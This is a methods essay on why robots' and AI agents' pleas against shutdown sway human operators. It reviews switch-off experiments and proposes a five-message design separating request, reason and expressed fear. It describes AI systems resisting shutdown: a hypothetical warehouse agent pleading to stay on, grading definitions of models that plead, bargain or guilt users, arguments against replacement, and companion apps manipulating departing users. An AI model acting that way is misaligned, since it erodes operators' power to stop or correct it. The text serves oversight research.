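# Separating Emotional Appeal from Plain Instruction in Studies of How AI Persuades Human Operators

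## What has to be told apart, and why

Messages from AI systems can change what the people supervising them do. Since the 2000s, researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) have studied one form of this influence in switch-off experiments, in which participants decide whether to turn off a machine, often after it has objected. Some hesitate or refuse. But an objection usually combines a request, a reason and an expressed feeling, and participants hear it in a laboratory where an experimenter is in charge, so researchers cannot tell from a refusal alone what influenced the participant.

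Suppose an employee supervises an AI agent that orders stock for a warehouse. The agent starts placing duplicate orders, so she opens the control panel to shut it down. A message appears: "Please leave me running. The orders are not finished, and I am afraid of being switched off." She closes the panel and leaves the agent running.

At least five things could have stopped her. She may have felt sorry for the agent. She may have done what it asked without feeling much, as people pass the salt when a neighbour asks. She may have deferred to an authority, perhaps because the company had introduced the agent as its "stock manager", or because her own boss had told her to keep it running. In a laboratory study, she may have guessed that the researchers hoped to see her relent, and obliged them. Or she may have worried about breaking something, such as a batch of half-finished orders. These motives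 can also act together.

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports several motives among 14 people who left a small humanoid robot running, 13 of them after it had pleaded to stay on. Eight felt sorry for the robot, six did not want to act against its will, three pointed out that they had a free choice, two feared doing something wrong, two were curious whether the robot would go on interacting, and one was surprised. Some people gave more than one reason. Nobody mentioned wanting to please the researchers, but people with that motive might not notice it, or might not admit it to the researchers. The paper gives reasons only for those who left the robot on. Another 30 people heard the same plea and tried to switch the robot off, and they may have felt just as sorry for it.

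### Operators, appeals and requests

An operator, such as the warehouse employee, is a person whose job includes deciding whether to keep an AI system running, give it access or correct it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the rule on human oversight of high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. The rule covers the overseer's ability to disregard or reverse a system's output and to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure.

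An emotional appeal is a message that tries to move someone by expressing or evoking a feeling. "I am afraid of being switched off" expresses fear, and "after all the work we have done together?" is meant to evoke guilt. According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), many commercial companion apps answered users' farewells with emotionally manipulative messages, and engagement after the goodbye sometimes rose as much as 14-fold. Researchers also test language models for appeals against shutdown. The grading instructions in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) count a model as resisting if it pleads, argues, bargains, stalls, asks for a backup copy of itself or plays on the user's emotions or guilt. This broad definition is reasonable for detecting resistance, but it is too broad to explain why a person gives in, because it puts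 arguments and emotional appeals under one label.

In a bare request, such as "Please leave me running," the speaker asks for something without giving a reason or expressing a feeling. People may comply out of politeness or habit. Human-robot interaction researchers sometimes describe the effect of a plea as compliance and sometimes as a response to emotion. *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of how people react when a robot shuts down, describes one earlier experiment in terms of compliance with the robot's request, then presents Horstmann and colleagues' finding about an emotional protest as similar.

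An authority cue is anything that signals a right to be obeyed, such as a role, a title or an experimenter's order. Horstmann and colleagues describe a robot version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter tells participants to give electric shocks to a learner who makes mistakes. With a robot as the learner, every participant went up to the maximum voltage, although they showed compassion for the robot and discomfort with the task. Because they obeyed despite their pity, counting the shocks would have measured only their obedience.

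A demand effect occurs when participants change their behaviour because of what they guess the researchers want. For example, someone might leave a pleading robot on because the experiment seems to be about kindness to robots. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, a systematic review, traces the idea to the psychologist Martin Orne, who noticed how readily participants played the "good subject". In Orne's account, they respond to preferences they infer from the situation, whereas a person who obeys an authority has usually been given an instruction. Participants can also know the hypothesis without acting on it. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told participants what the researchers expected, which shifted their beliefs about the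 hypothesis but did not measurably change their behaviour.

Apparent sentience is the impression that a system can feel, whether or not it can. Every participant in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) treated a chatbot as sentient, and one described the exchange as "a conversation between two sentient beings". In all but one person's logs, the chatbot had claimed emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. These people's conversations had gone badly wrong, so the logs don't show how common the impression is among users in general. Apparent sentience differs from an emotional appeal because it is an impression the reader has, not part of the message. An operator may read "I am afraid" and not believe it, or may think a system has feelings even though it has never mentioned any.

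### Separating the causes by experiment

Experimenters begin by randomly assigning participants to different versions of a situation. The groups then differ at the outset only by chance, so a large enough difference in behaviour afterwards suggests that the version they received caused it. Experimenters also need a control condition that matches the treatment in everything except the factor under test.

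Most switch-off experiments are hard to interpret because of their control conditions. In the study by Horstmann and colleagues, the robot in the control condition stayed silent. In the treatment condition it said "Please do not switch me off!", which is a request, and "I am scared that it will not brighten up again", which expresses a feeling and gives a reason. The conditions therefore differ in the request, the feeling and the reason, and also in the surprise of hearing a machine speak up. If a researcher wants to attribute the result to the fear, every other difference is a confound, meaning that it varies along with the fear and could explain the result instead. A better control for that purpose would keep the voice, the length, the request and as much of the reason as possible, and remove only the fear.

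Even a careful edit can leave a confound, because readers draw inferences from what they read. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the example of a survey that describes a country as either "a democracy" or "not a democracy". The label also changes where respondents think the country is, since many democracies are in Europe, so a difference in their answers may have little to do with democracy.

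Their argument carries over to a plea in a few symbols. Let Z be 1 if the operator reads a message that mentions fear and 0 if she reads the same message without it. Let Y be 1 if she leaves the system running and 0 if she does not. Random assignment lets a researcher estimate the average of Y(Z = 1) − Y(Z = 0), the effect of the wording. The researcher usually wants something else, the effect of D, her belief that the system is afraid. To get from the wording to D, the researcher must assume that her other relevant beliefs about the situation, B, are the same under both messages:

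B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

Dafoe and colleagues call this condition information equivalence, and only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed showed any awareness of the problem. A system that reports fear could easily violate the condition. The operator might conclude that the system is more advanced than she had thought, or that it has a malfunction she should investigate before touching anything. Either belief could make her pause even if she felt no pity.

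Describing an AI as having feelings can also make it seem more autonomous. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) distinguish sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, from autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. They had 256 people read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant described either as having senses and moods or as lacking both. Average ratings of Corion's sentience were about 69 out of 100 in the first group and 6 in the second. The description of senses and moods also raised ratings of Corion's autonomy by 1.64 standard deviations, a very large effect. In a separate experiment, a description of autonomy raised perceived sentience by 1.30 standard deviations. A reader of "I am afraid" may therefore be responding to what looks like a will. In the study by Horstmann and colleagues, six of the people who spared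 the robot gave its will as their reason. The researchers favour perceived autonomy as the explanation of their result, though their robot expressed a will and a fear together.

A factorial design helps with this kind of problem because it crosses two or more factors, so researchers can estimate the effect of each and their interaction, which is how much the effect of one depends on the other. In another experiment, Pauketat and colleagues randomly assigned 741 people to read that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. A similar design could show whether an expression of fear stops operators only when they already think the system can feel. But a factorial design separates only the factors it crosses. Horstmann and colleagues also used a two-by-two design, but their factors were the robot's earlier conversational style and whether it objected. The objection always included both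 the request and the fear, so the study could not separate their effects.

Researchers also need to know whether a treatment changed what they meant it to change, and they test this with a manipulation check. Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, describe an experiment in which one group watches an anxiety-inducing video and the other watches tranquil landscapes. The usual check compares the two groups' anxiety. A stricter one also measures a neighbouring state, such as fear, to confirm that the video did not change it. In a switch-off study, the stricter check would measure how sorry participants felt for the system, and also how risky the shutdown seemed to them and whether they thought the system had any right to a say.

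Many studies have no check of either kind. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* cites Chester and Lasko's analysis of 348 manipulations in a leading social psychology journal, which found that 48% rested on face validity alone, meaning that they looked right, and only a third came with a manipulation check. But Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) point out in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* that a check can itself alter behaviour. An operator who must rate her pity before she decides may become more pitying, or more suspicious. Even if pity and the decision are correlated, an unmeasured factor may be causing both.

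*Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* uses a scheme, dating back to Cook and Campbell, that sorts such worries by the kind of conclusion they threaten. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the difference in outcome. Construct validity concerns whether the treatment and measures represent the general ideas the researcher names, such as "emotional appeal". External validity concerns whether the result holds for other people, places and versions of the treatment. The pleading-robot experiment has fairly good internal validity because the robot's objection was randomly assigned, though a demand effect would weaken it. Its construct validity is weaker when it is cited as evidence about emotion in particular. Its external validity for operators is uncertain because nearly all of the 85 participants were students, and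 they had known the robot for about ten minutes.

### What follows for oversight

What an organisation should do depends on which explanation is correct. If feeling drives the effect, limiting emotional language in the messages that operators see, or training operators to expect it, may help. Some legislatures have begun to impose such limits, mainly to protect children. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation or delete an account. (In the act, "operator" means the company that provides the chatbot.) Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve American states with laws on such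 chatbots, but all except Hawaii make exceptions for business uses, so these laws would do little for the warehouse employee.

If the operator was simply complying with the agent's request, deleting the expression of fear from its message would leave the request in place. Clear rules about whose requests count would probably do more. A company could state in writing that only two named managers may postpone a shutdown, and that they should weigh a message from the agent as information and never treat it as an instruction. If she was deferring to authority, the company could stop giving its agents managerial titles and confirm that the operator outranks them. Neither rule would do much for an operator who pities the system, because she can know that the decision is hers and still not want to make it.

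Worry about breaking something is also different, because it may be justified. Stopping an agent halfway through a batch of orders can do real damage. A pause that the operator can reverse and a shutdown procedure that she has practised would help, but training her to resist emotional messages would not address the worry. If the result is a demand effect, meaning that participants were only obliging the researchers, it may not appear in a workplace at all, and a company that rewrote its agents' messages because of it would then gain nothing.

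A limit on emotional language would also let through unemotional arguments against shutdown. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a definition of shutdown avoidance in which a model argues against being replaced by citing transition risks, sunk costs or the loss of institutional memory, none of which expresses a feeling. Blocking reasons as well would be a poor solution, because a warning that a backup has not finished may be true, and the operator needs to hear it. She could pass the warning to a colleague who can check the backup without going through the agent.

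## Robots that ask not to be switched off

Most of the evidence on pleas against shutdown comes from a few laboratory experiments with small talking robots. An early one, perhaps the first, was modelled on the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* where an astronaut disconnects the computer HAL 9000 piece by piece while its speech slows and it finally sings "Daisy Bell". In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) asked participants to switch off the iCat, a robot 38 centimetres tall with a movable face, in a similar way.

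Each participant first spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with the robot as a partner. The researchers varied whether the robot's suggestions were good or poor, and whether it asked politely to make one or insisted that it was its turn. An experimenter in another room controlled the robot in what HRI researchers call a Wizard of Oz set-up, where a hidden person controls a machine that participants take to be autonomous.

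Participants had read beforehand that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter gave the order by walkie-talkie, the robot immediately began to beg, saying things like "You are not going to switch me off are you?" Participants switched it off by turning a dial, which slowed the robot's speech. If they turned the dial back, its speech sped up again.

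All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds when it had been intelligent and agreeable, 17.7 when it had been agreeable but unintelligent, 15.3 when it had been intelligent but disagreeable, and 11.8 when it had been neither. Both traits had a statistically significant effect, though the effect of intelligence was only just significant (p = 0.048). These averages are rough, because each comes from eight or eleven people, and the standard deviation in the slowest group was 23 seconds. The researchers had excluded 11 of their 49 participants, mostly because a software fault kept repeating the same puzzle, and they advise "great care" with the results.

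The experiment can show that a robot's earlier conduct affects how quickly people switch it off once it begs. But every participant heard the robot beg, so without a silent robot for comparison, we can't tell whether begging itself slows people down.

The experimenter had left the room and did not press anyone after the first order. Participants could have left the robot on, but they had both a written and a spoken instruction, so they can hardly have doubted what the experimenter wanted. None of the 38 participants refused, which is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 9%. Later accounts have made the experiment sound more coercive than it was. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*, for example, describes an observing scientist who forced everyone to turn the machine off.

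### A plea compared with silence

Eleven years later, Horstmann and colleagues added a comparison with a robot that did not object to being switched off. They used a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and recruited 89 participants, four of whom were lost to technical problems. Each person planned a week's activities with the robot and then answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With some participants the robot was sociable, joking, talking about its upcoming birthday and claiming to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the others it was functional, and only recorded each answer and moved on. Within each style, the robot objected to being switched off for some participants and stayed silent for the rest, which made four groups.

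At the end, the experimenter announced over a loudspeaker that saving the data would take some time, and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." In two of the groups, the robot then begged to stay on and said it was scared, while in the other two it stayed silent.

Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on (30.2%). Of the 42 who did not, one did (2.4%). The difference is about 28 percentage points. Its standard error follows from the two proportions and the two group sizes:

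√(0.302 × 0.698 / 43 + 0.024 × 0.976 / 42) ≈ 0.074

The 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) is roughly 13 to 42 points. The objection almost certainly had some effect in this experiment, but the study is too small to determine whether it stopped about one person in eight or two in five.

The robot's conversational style had no detectable effect on whether people left it on, or on how much its objection influenced that choice. Only 14 people left the robot on, so the study could easily have missed such effects.

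Later summaries tend to overstate the finding. *It was Tragic* reports that participants tended to see more human-like traits in the protesting robot and kept it turned on, but 30 of the 43 tried to switch it off. Horstmann and colleagues propose that the objection made the robot seem more human, but they did not test this with the participants' questionnaire ratings of how human and how alive it seemed. They analysed only the ratings of how likeable it was.

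### A request against an instruction

In the 2018 study the experimenter only offered a choice. *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) describes a later experiment, Spatola's *Switch off a Robot, Switch off a Mind?* (2019), in which a person asked participants to turn off a Nao robot while it protested. Participants who believed that mind and body are separate had more negative attitudes towards robots, and were more likely to turn the Nao off, than those who thought the mind results from cognitive processes that a robot might reproduce. This is only a correlation, because participants already held these beliefs, and some other difference between the two groups could explain it. Őrsi and colleagues add that Spatola gave no raw frequencies, which makes it hard to compare the rate of refusal with theirs.

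Their own experiment, at the University of Debrecen in Hungary, involved 106 students with no previous experience of humanoid robots. Before the task, the experimenter told each student to turn the Nao robot off afterward. In one group, the student and robot guided each other across a board of tiles as equals. In another, the student was the robot's superior, and only the student gave permissions and prohibitions. In the third, the student described a route through an imaginary landscape, and neither depended on the other. As the student was about to turn the robot off, it said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

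Őrsi and colleagues report that 35 of the 106 students (33%) did not turn the robot off, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 42%. This share varied little with the student's position, at 34% among equals, 29% among superiors and 36% among those who had only talked with the robot (p = 0.777).

These 35 people may not all have refused to turn the robot off. The experimenter sat behind a partition in the same room, and the researchers counted students as leaving the robot on if they told the experimenter that they would rather not switch it off, or that they were unsure how to proceed. The experimenter assured the undecided students that turning the robot off would not harm it, and the researchers write that "either way, they turned the robot off". Asking for help pauses a shutdown, which is milder than refusing it, but their article does not give separate numbers for the two responses.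 *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions* (Őrsi, 2024), a summary of Őrsi's doctoral thesis, describes the same outcome differently, as students reporting that they had finished the task but leaving the robot on.

Everyone in this experiment heard the plea, so there is again no comparison with a silent robot. The timing partly makes up for this, because the students were already carrying out the instruction when the robot spoke, and most of the 35 would probably have turned it off if nothing had interrupted them. A loud beep or an unrelated remark might also have interrupted some of them, but the experiment tested neither.

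Őrsi concludes that about a third of people will obey an unexpected request from a humanoid robot regardless of the context. Similar shares of participants left the robot on in Debrecen and in the 2018 study, but "leaving the robot on" meant different things in the two studies. Both samples were also mostly or entirely students, and both robots were Naos that expressed fear. In the 2007 experiment, which used a different robot, nobody gave in. Many differences could account for that, including the warning about erased memory and the wording of the plea, since the one line that Bartneck and colleagues quote expresses disbelief more than fear.

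### From these results to "emotional appeals work"

People often cite these experiments as evidence that emotional appeals persuade a machine's operators. That conclusion depends on several claims, some of which have stronger evidence than others.

Some people leave a robot running after it pleads. Horstmann and colleagues filmed 13 people who never tried to switch it off, and an unknown number of people in the Debrecen experiment also refused to switch the robot off.

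A study must also show that the plea caused people to leave the robot on. Only the 2018 study offers direct evidence of this, because it alone randomly assigned participants to hear either an objection or nothing. The 28-point gap between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of those who left the robot on may have been trying to please the researchers, but even then the plea would have prompted them to do so.

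Then the expressed fear must have made the difference, and not something else in the plea. At this point the argument fails. Let *s* be the share of people who leave the robot on when it stays silent, *r* the share who do so after a bare request, and *f* the share who do so after the full plea. The measured effect is the sum of two parts:

f − s = (r − s) + (f − r)

The first part, *r* − *s*, is the effect of being asked. The second, *f* − *r*, is the effect of the rest of the plea, including the fear. The 2018 study provides *f* (30%) and *s* (2%) but not *r*. If *r* were 25%, meaning that 25% of people would spare a robot that only said "Please do not switch me off!", asking would account for 23 of the 28 points and the rest of the plea for five. If *r* were only 5%, asking would account for three points and the rest of the plea for 25. The published numbers fit both cases equally well,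 and they would also fit a case in which *r* is above 30% because the mention of fear put people off.

None of the experiments described so far is known to have included a group that heard a bare request. In the 2007 study and the Debrecen study, every participant heard the robot's whole plea. The 2018 study compared a plea with silence, and the description of Spatola's experiment mentions only a protest. The recent study *It was Tragic* had no such group either, because its robot did not speak.

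That study suggests why a robot that says nothing is a poor substitute for one that gives an unemotional message. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm moved as if it were interested in their work. The researcher then asked them to turn the arm off "to prevent overheating". For half of them, the motors all cut out at once, as they normally do, and the arm collapsed. Of these 20 students, 17 described this in negative terms such as "lifeless" or "dying". For the other half, the arm slowly folded itself up first, and 17 of 20 used neutral terms such as "going to sleep". So people can feel uneasy about switching off a robot that has never mentioned a feeling. If they already feel this way, a plain request may be enough to make them act on pity, and a purely emotional message may add little. But the students gave their descriptions after watching the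 arm shut down, so the study doesn't show what they felt before they pressed the button.

The last claim is that the fear worked by moving people emotionally rather than, for instance, by making the robot seem to have a will of its own. The main evidence is the reasons participants in the 2018 study gave afterwards, most often pity or respect for the robot's will.

Pity for the robot and respect for its will are hard to separate as reasons. One man whose answer illustrates pity wrote: "He asked me to leave him on, because otherwise he would be scared." He mentions the request first, then the fear. Another, whose answer illustrates respect for the robot's will, wrote that he would have felt guilty, partly because the interaction had been fun. Coders will not always classify such answers the same way, and their agreement here was only modest (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, where 1 is perfect).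 The answers make it likely that pity influenced some people, but they can't show that these people would have switched off a robot that made the same request without mentioning fear.

### What hesitation can mean

Nobody refused to switch the robot off in the 2007 experiment, so its main result concerns how long people hesitated. Bartneck and colleagues used hesitation as a measure of how alive the robot seemed, reasoning that people should have no trouble switching off something they consider a mere machine. According to *It was Tragic*, researchers have also used it as an indicator of empathy. But a delay shows only that something slowed the person down. None of the 2007 questionnaire results concerns whether the robot seemed alive, so the conclusion that it did depends on interpreting the delay as a sign of this.

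The participants had other reasons to be slow to switch off the intelligent, agreeable robot. It had helped them in the game, and the researchers mention the social rule of returning favors. The participants also believed that the study was meant to develop the robot's personality and that switching the robot off would erase it, so they may have been reluctant to waste a personality that had turned out well. Some may just have been listening to the robot beg, since the time it spent begging counted toward the delay. Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average in every group, so nearly all of the delay came before they started to turn it.

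The other experiments timed people differently:

| Experiment | Clock starts | Clock stops | People timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | When the experimenter gives the order | When the dial is fully off | All 38 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | When the robot's objection ends or, if it stays silent, when the announcement ends | At the first attempt to switch the robot off | 69 people who tried to switch it off |
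| Őrsi and colleagues | When the robot's plea ends | When the student starts to press the button, or tells the experimenter of a refusal or doubt | All 106 |

Times from one experiment therefore can't be compared with those from another. Őrsi compares his slowest group, which averaged 45.2 seconds, with the slowest in the 2018 study, which averaged 14.4, and concludes that the request distracted his participants more. But he grouped the students by their decision as well as their position, and those who left the robot on generally took longer. The 2018 averages exclude anyone who left the robot on.

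Random assignment had made the groups in the 2018 study comparable, but the timing analysis then left out 13 people who had heard the robot's objection and only one who had not. If those 13 were the people most affected by the objection, as seems likely, the remaining times probably understate how much it slowed people down.

Even so, the times show a clear and unexpected pattern. These are the averages in seconds, with standard deviations in brackets:

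| Earlier conversation | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 6.2 (4.6) | 5.1 (2.2) |
| Functional | 14.4 (15.4) | 4.3 (2.5) |

Horstmann and colleagues predicted that people would hesitate longest when a sociable robot objected to being switched off. Instead, the objection added about one second of hesitation after a sociable conversation and about ten seconds after a functional one. In the slowest group, the standard deviation was larger than the average. Because hesitation times can't be negative, a few very slow people must have pulled the average up.

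Participants liked the sociable version of the robot better, and this greater liking went with slightly more anxiety after the switch-off, but it did not explain how long they hesitated. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. They estimated that the effect of conversational style on hesitation through likeability was about half a second, with a confidence interval that included zero. This counts against the idea that people delay because they are fond of a robot. It doesn't rule out pity, because a person can pity a machine without liking it, and because the analysis tested the effect of the earlier conversation, not the robot's objection.

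In the 2007 study, by contrast, participants took longer to switch off the agreeable robot than the disagreeable one. The two studies differed in too many ways to tell which better shows how liking a robot affects the delay.

Horstmann and colleagues attribute their result to conflicting impressions. A participant who has spent ten minutes with a machine that only records answers hears it express fear, and needs a moment to make sense of the change. After the sociable conversation, the participant has less to make sense of because the robot has been talking about its feelings all along. This explanation fits the results well, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them and did not measure confusion or surprise.

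The results also suggest that some people hesitated out of curiosity. The robot's objection slowed people with a fairly positive view of robots, while people with very negative attitudes took about the same time whether it objected or not. A similar pattern appeared among people who were keen on technology, although the statistical evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.077). Such people may have waited to see what the robot would do next, which someone watching the video could easily mistake for reluctance.

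In Debrecen, the average time to a decision was 19.6 seconds, and surprise was the most common reaction that might explain a pause. In interviews after the experiment, 51 of the 106 students expressed surprise, 27 uncertainty and 26 fear. Six felt they lacked expertise, including one who was "afraid of ruining it". Őrsi interprets such pauses as the result of something unexpected interrupting behaviour, and warns that a person working with a dangerous machine should not have to stop for many seconds because a robot has said something odd.

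Students who reported more tension about the robot's request were also more likely to leave it on. The tension score combined four statements: the request had surprised them, it had scared them, they had been very unsure whether to turn the robot off, and they had found it hard to choose between the robot and the experimenter. These are different states of mind, so the score cannot show which of them mattered. The students also rated the statements after making their decision. Someone who had just told the experimenter "I don't know what to do" would naturally agree that they had been unsure, and the researchers would already have counted that person as leaving the robot on. The result also comes from a reduced model, which the researchers made by removing variables from a larger one that had not fitted the data significantly.

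Őrsi and colleagues write that the tense students may have been too shocked to do anything, or may have been obeying a fearful agent, and that they cannot tell which from their set-up.

Surprise explains a delay better than a refusal. In the 2018 study, the experimenter came back only after a couple of minutes. Most people would have recovered from a shock by then, yet 13 of those who heard the objection had still not tried to switch the robot off. The sociable robot's earlier remarks about its feelings also seem to have made its objection much less surprising, since the objection added only one second to the delay. If surprise had been the main reason for leaving the robot on, the objection should have persuaded far fewer people after a sociable conversation. The researchers found no sign of that, although with so few refusals they might have missed it. In Debrecen, surprise may account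 for a good part of the 35, because a student could count as leaving the robot on just by telling the experimenter that they didn't know what to do.

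## A request, a reason or a feeling

The plea in Horstmann and colleagues' 2018 experiment combined a request, an expression of fear and a hint that the robot might not restart. The robot said it was scared "that it will not brighten up again". This hint could make people cautious without arousing any pity, just as they leave a laptop alone while it installs an update. The robot also began with "No!", which could simply startle people.

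The hint about restarting is vague. The researchers write that participants felt sorry for the robot because of its fears of the darkness, but one woman recalled that it was scared "to not wake up again (or something like that)". A fear of the dark gives a participant no practical reason to leave the robot on, but if the robot may not wake up, switching it off could break it, and a careful participant might want to ask someone first. The robot in Debrecen mentioned only the dark, so its plea gave less warning of possible damage.

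### Five messages

To separate these parts, a researcher could randomly assign each participant to one of five messages, or "arms" of the experiment:

| Arm | What the machine says |
|---|---|
| A: silence | Nothing |
| B: bare request | "Please do not switch me off." |
| C: request with neutral reason | "Please do not switch me off. It is possible that I will not start up again." |
| D: request with feeling | "Please do not switch me off. I am scared that I will not start up again." |
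| E: feeling without request | "I am scared that I will not start up again." |

If each letter also stands for the percentage of people in that arm who leave the machine on, four comparisons are of interest:

| Contrast | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| B − A | The effect of hearing the machine speak and make a request |
| C − B | The effect of adding the reason |
| D − C | The effect of expressing fear while giving the same reason |
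| (D − B) − (E − A) | How much more the fearful sentence adds after a request than on its own |

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 2% of people leave the machine on in arm A, 18% in B, 22% in C and 30% in D. The figures for A and D resemble the 2018 results. The total effect then splits into three parts:

D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C)

28 = 16 + 4 + 8

The request accounts for 16 points, the reason for 4 and the expressed fear for 8. A researcher who ran only A and D might credit the fear with all 28 points instead of 8. A researcher who also tested the bare request would still credit the fear with 12 points, 4 of which come from the warning about restarting.

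Suppose that 10% (another invented number) leave the machine on in arm E. The fearful sentence then adds 12 points after a request (30 − 18) but only 8 on its own (10 − 2), so the interaction is 4 points. The size of each part therefore depends on the order in which the researcher adds them. The request, for example, adds 16 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes after the fearful sentence. Both calculations are correct, so anyone who reports the effect of a feeling should also report which message they added it to.

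The interaction also depends on the scale. Many researchers analyse yes-or-no decisions using odds, here the number of people who leave the machine on divided by the number who switch it off. In the invented example, the fearful sentence multiplies the odds by about 5.4 on its own and by about 2 after a request, so on this scale its effect is weaker after a request. Percentage points are more useful for oversight because they show how many more shutdowns would fail.

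One of the two gaps left by the five arms is the use of silence as a baseline. B − A and E − A both include the surprise of hearing the machine speak, but D − B does not because the machine speaks in both arms. Any effect of that surprise would make the fearful sentence look stronger on its own and distort the interaction. Replacing silence with an irrelevant remark, such as "The battery is at 60 percent," would deal with this.

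The experiment also lacks an arm in which the machine gives the neutral reason without a request. Without one, a researcher cannot tell whether people in arm E are responding to the fear or to the warning. Filling both gaps would make the experiment larger and more expensive, so a researcher mainly interested in expressed fear might reasonably drop E and concentrate on B, C and D.

### Keeping the rest of the message constant

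The messages in C and D have the same number of words and differ only in whether they use "It is possible that" or "I am scared that". The researcher could also have matched the length with "The log shows that", but this would give participants evidence of a fault, and they might leave the machine on because they believed it. Even the messages in the table may not convey exactly the same information, since a listener could take fear as a sign that the danger is serious. The researcher could check this by having a separate group read the messages and estimate how likely the machine is to fail to restart, then revising the wording if the estimates differ.

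*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) shows why such checks are necessary. In its experiment, language models added emotional framing to fallacious arguments, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning stayed the same, whether the text stayed coherent and how much its length changed. Most models preserved the reasoning perfectly, except when they used vivid language. But coherence scores ranged from perfect to zero, depending on the model and the technique. An emotional version of a message can therefore keep its logic but be less coherent, which could hide the effect of the emotion.

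Voice is harder to match than text. A trembling voice expresses fear whatever the words are, so a test of the wording needs the same flat delivery throughout. If the machine speaks, the researcher can record "Please do not switch me off" once and use the same clip in B, C and D. *When Robots Object* (Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, 2015) raises a related problem with an earlier study of robots that protested against commands. Those robots spoke aloud, so people might have responded to the speech rather than to the content of the objection. The subtitle cites evidence for the usefulness of "verbal, but not necessarily spoken protest", which suggests that a written objection can also influence people.

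The machine's body may matter less. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014), participants dealt with a small robot that verbally protested a command. In the initial results, whether the robot looked human did not significantly affect their behaviour or how much agency they thought it had. This mildly supports applying findings from humanoid robots to other machines. But both kinds of robot protested, so the comparison does not show which part of a protest influences people.

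A robot's gestures need to match across the arms of a study. Hoffmann and Krämer (2021), in *The persuasive power of robot touch*, had 48 students talk with a Nao robot in a counselling session. Students whom the robot touched on the hand, for no practical reason, complied significantly more often with a request it made. They also reported feeling better, but they did not rate the robot differently. So if a robot reached out only when it said it was scared, a study could not separate the effect of the words from that of the gesture. Similar ratings of the robot in two arms would not prove that the arms were well matched.

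Urgency is the remaining difficulty. The 2018 plea opened with "No!", and both of its sentences ended in exclamation marks. A researcher could put "No!" in every spoken arm or in none of them, but should not put it only in the fearful one.

### Evidence on requests

The switch-off experiments did not include a bare request, so evidence about how well asking works has to come from other situations. Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, studied a conflict over a small lift. In an online experiment, 335 people imagined that they were short of time and carrying heavy shopping when a delivery robot arrived at the same lift. They watched first-person videos and chose who would go first. Anyone who gave way had to wait 30 seconds in front of the screen.

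The robot said nothing in one round. In the next it said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!", and with either wording it explained that it urgently had to deliver the food before it got cold. In each of six groups, between 34% and 48% of people gave way to the silent robot, and between 50% and 83% did after it spoke. The increases ranged from 16 to 35 percentage points, and all but the smallest were statistically significant.

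These increases are as large as the whole effect of the plea in 2018, yet the robot at the lift expressed no feeling. The paper calls the polite version an "appeal", but it is not an emotional one. Letting a robot use a lift is different from leaving it switched on. The robot also gave a reason whenever it made a request, so the comparison corresponds to C − A, not B − A. The silent round always came first, so some people may have given way in the next round because they felt it was the robot's turn.

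Babel and colleagues conclude that the polite request was no more effective than the command, having found no significant difference in any of three pairs of groups. But more people gave way to the polite robot in every pair: 68% against 50%, 83% against 65%, and 62% against 56%. The average difference is about 14 points, with a standard error of about 5 points given roughly 56 people in each group, so politeness probably did help. A pleading robot that says "please" should therefore be compared with one that says "please" but doesn't plead.

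### Evidence on reasons

The best-known test of a request with and without a reason is an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 adults who were about to use a copier at the City University of New York and asked to go first, with either 5 or 20 pages to copy. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

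| People who agreed | Request only | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

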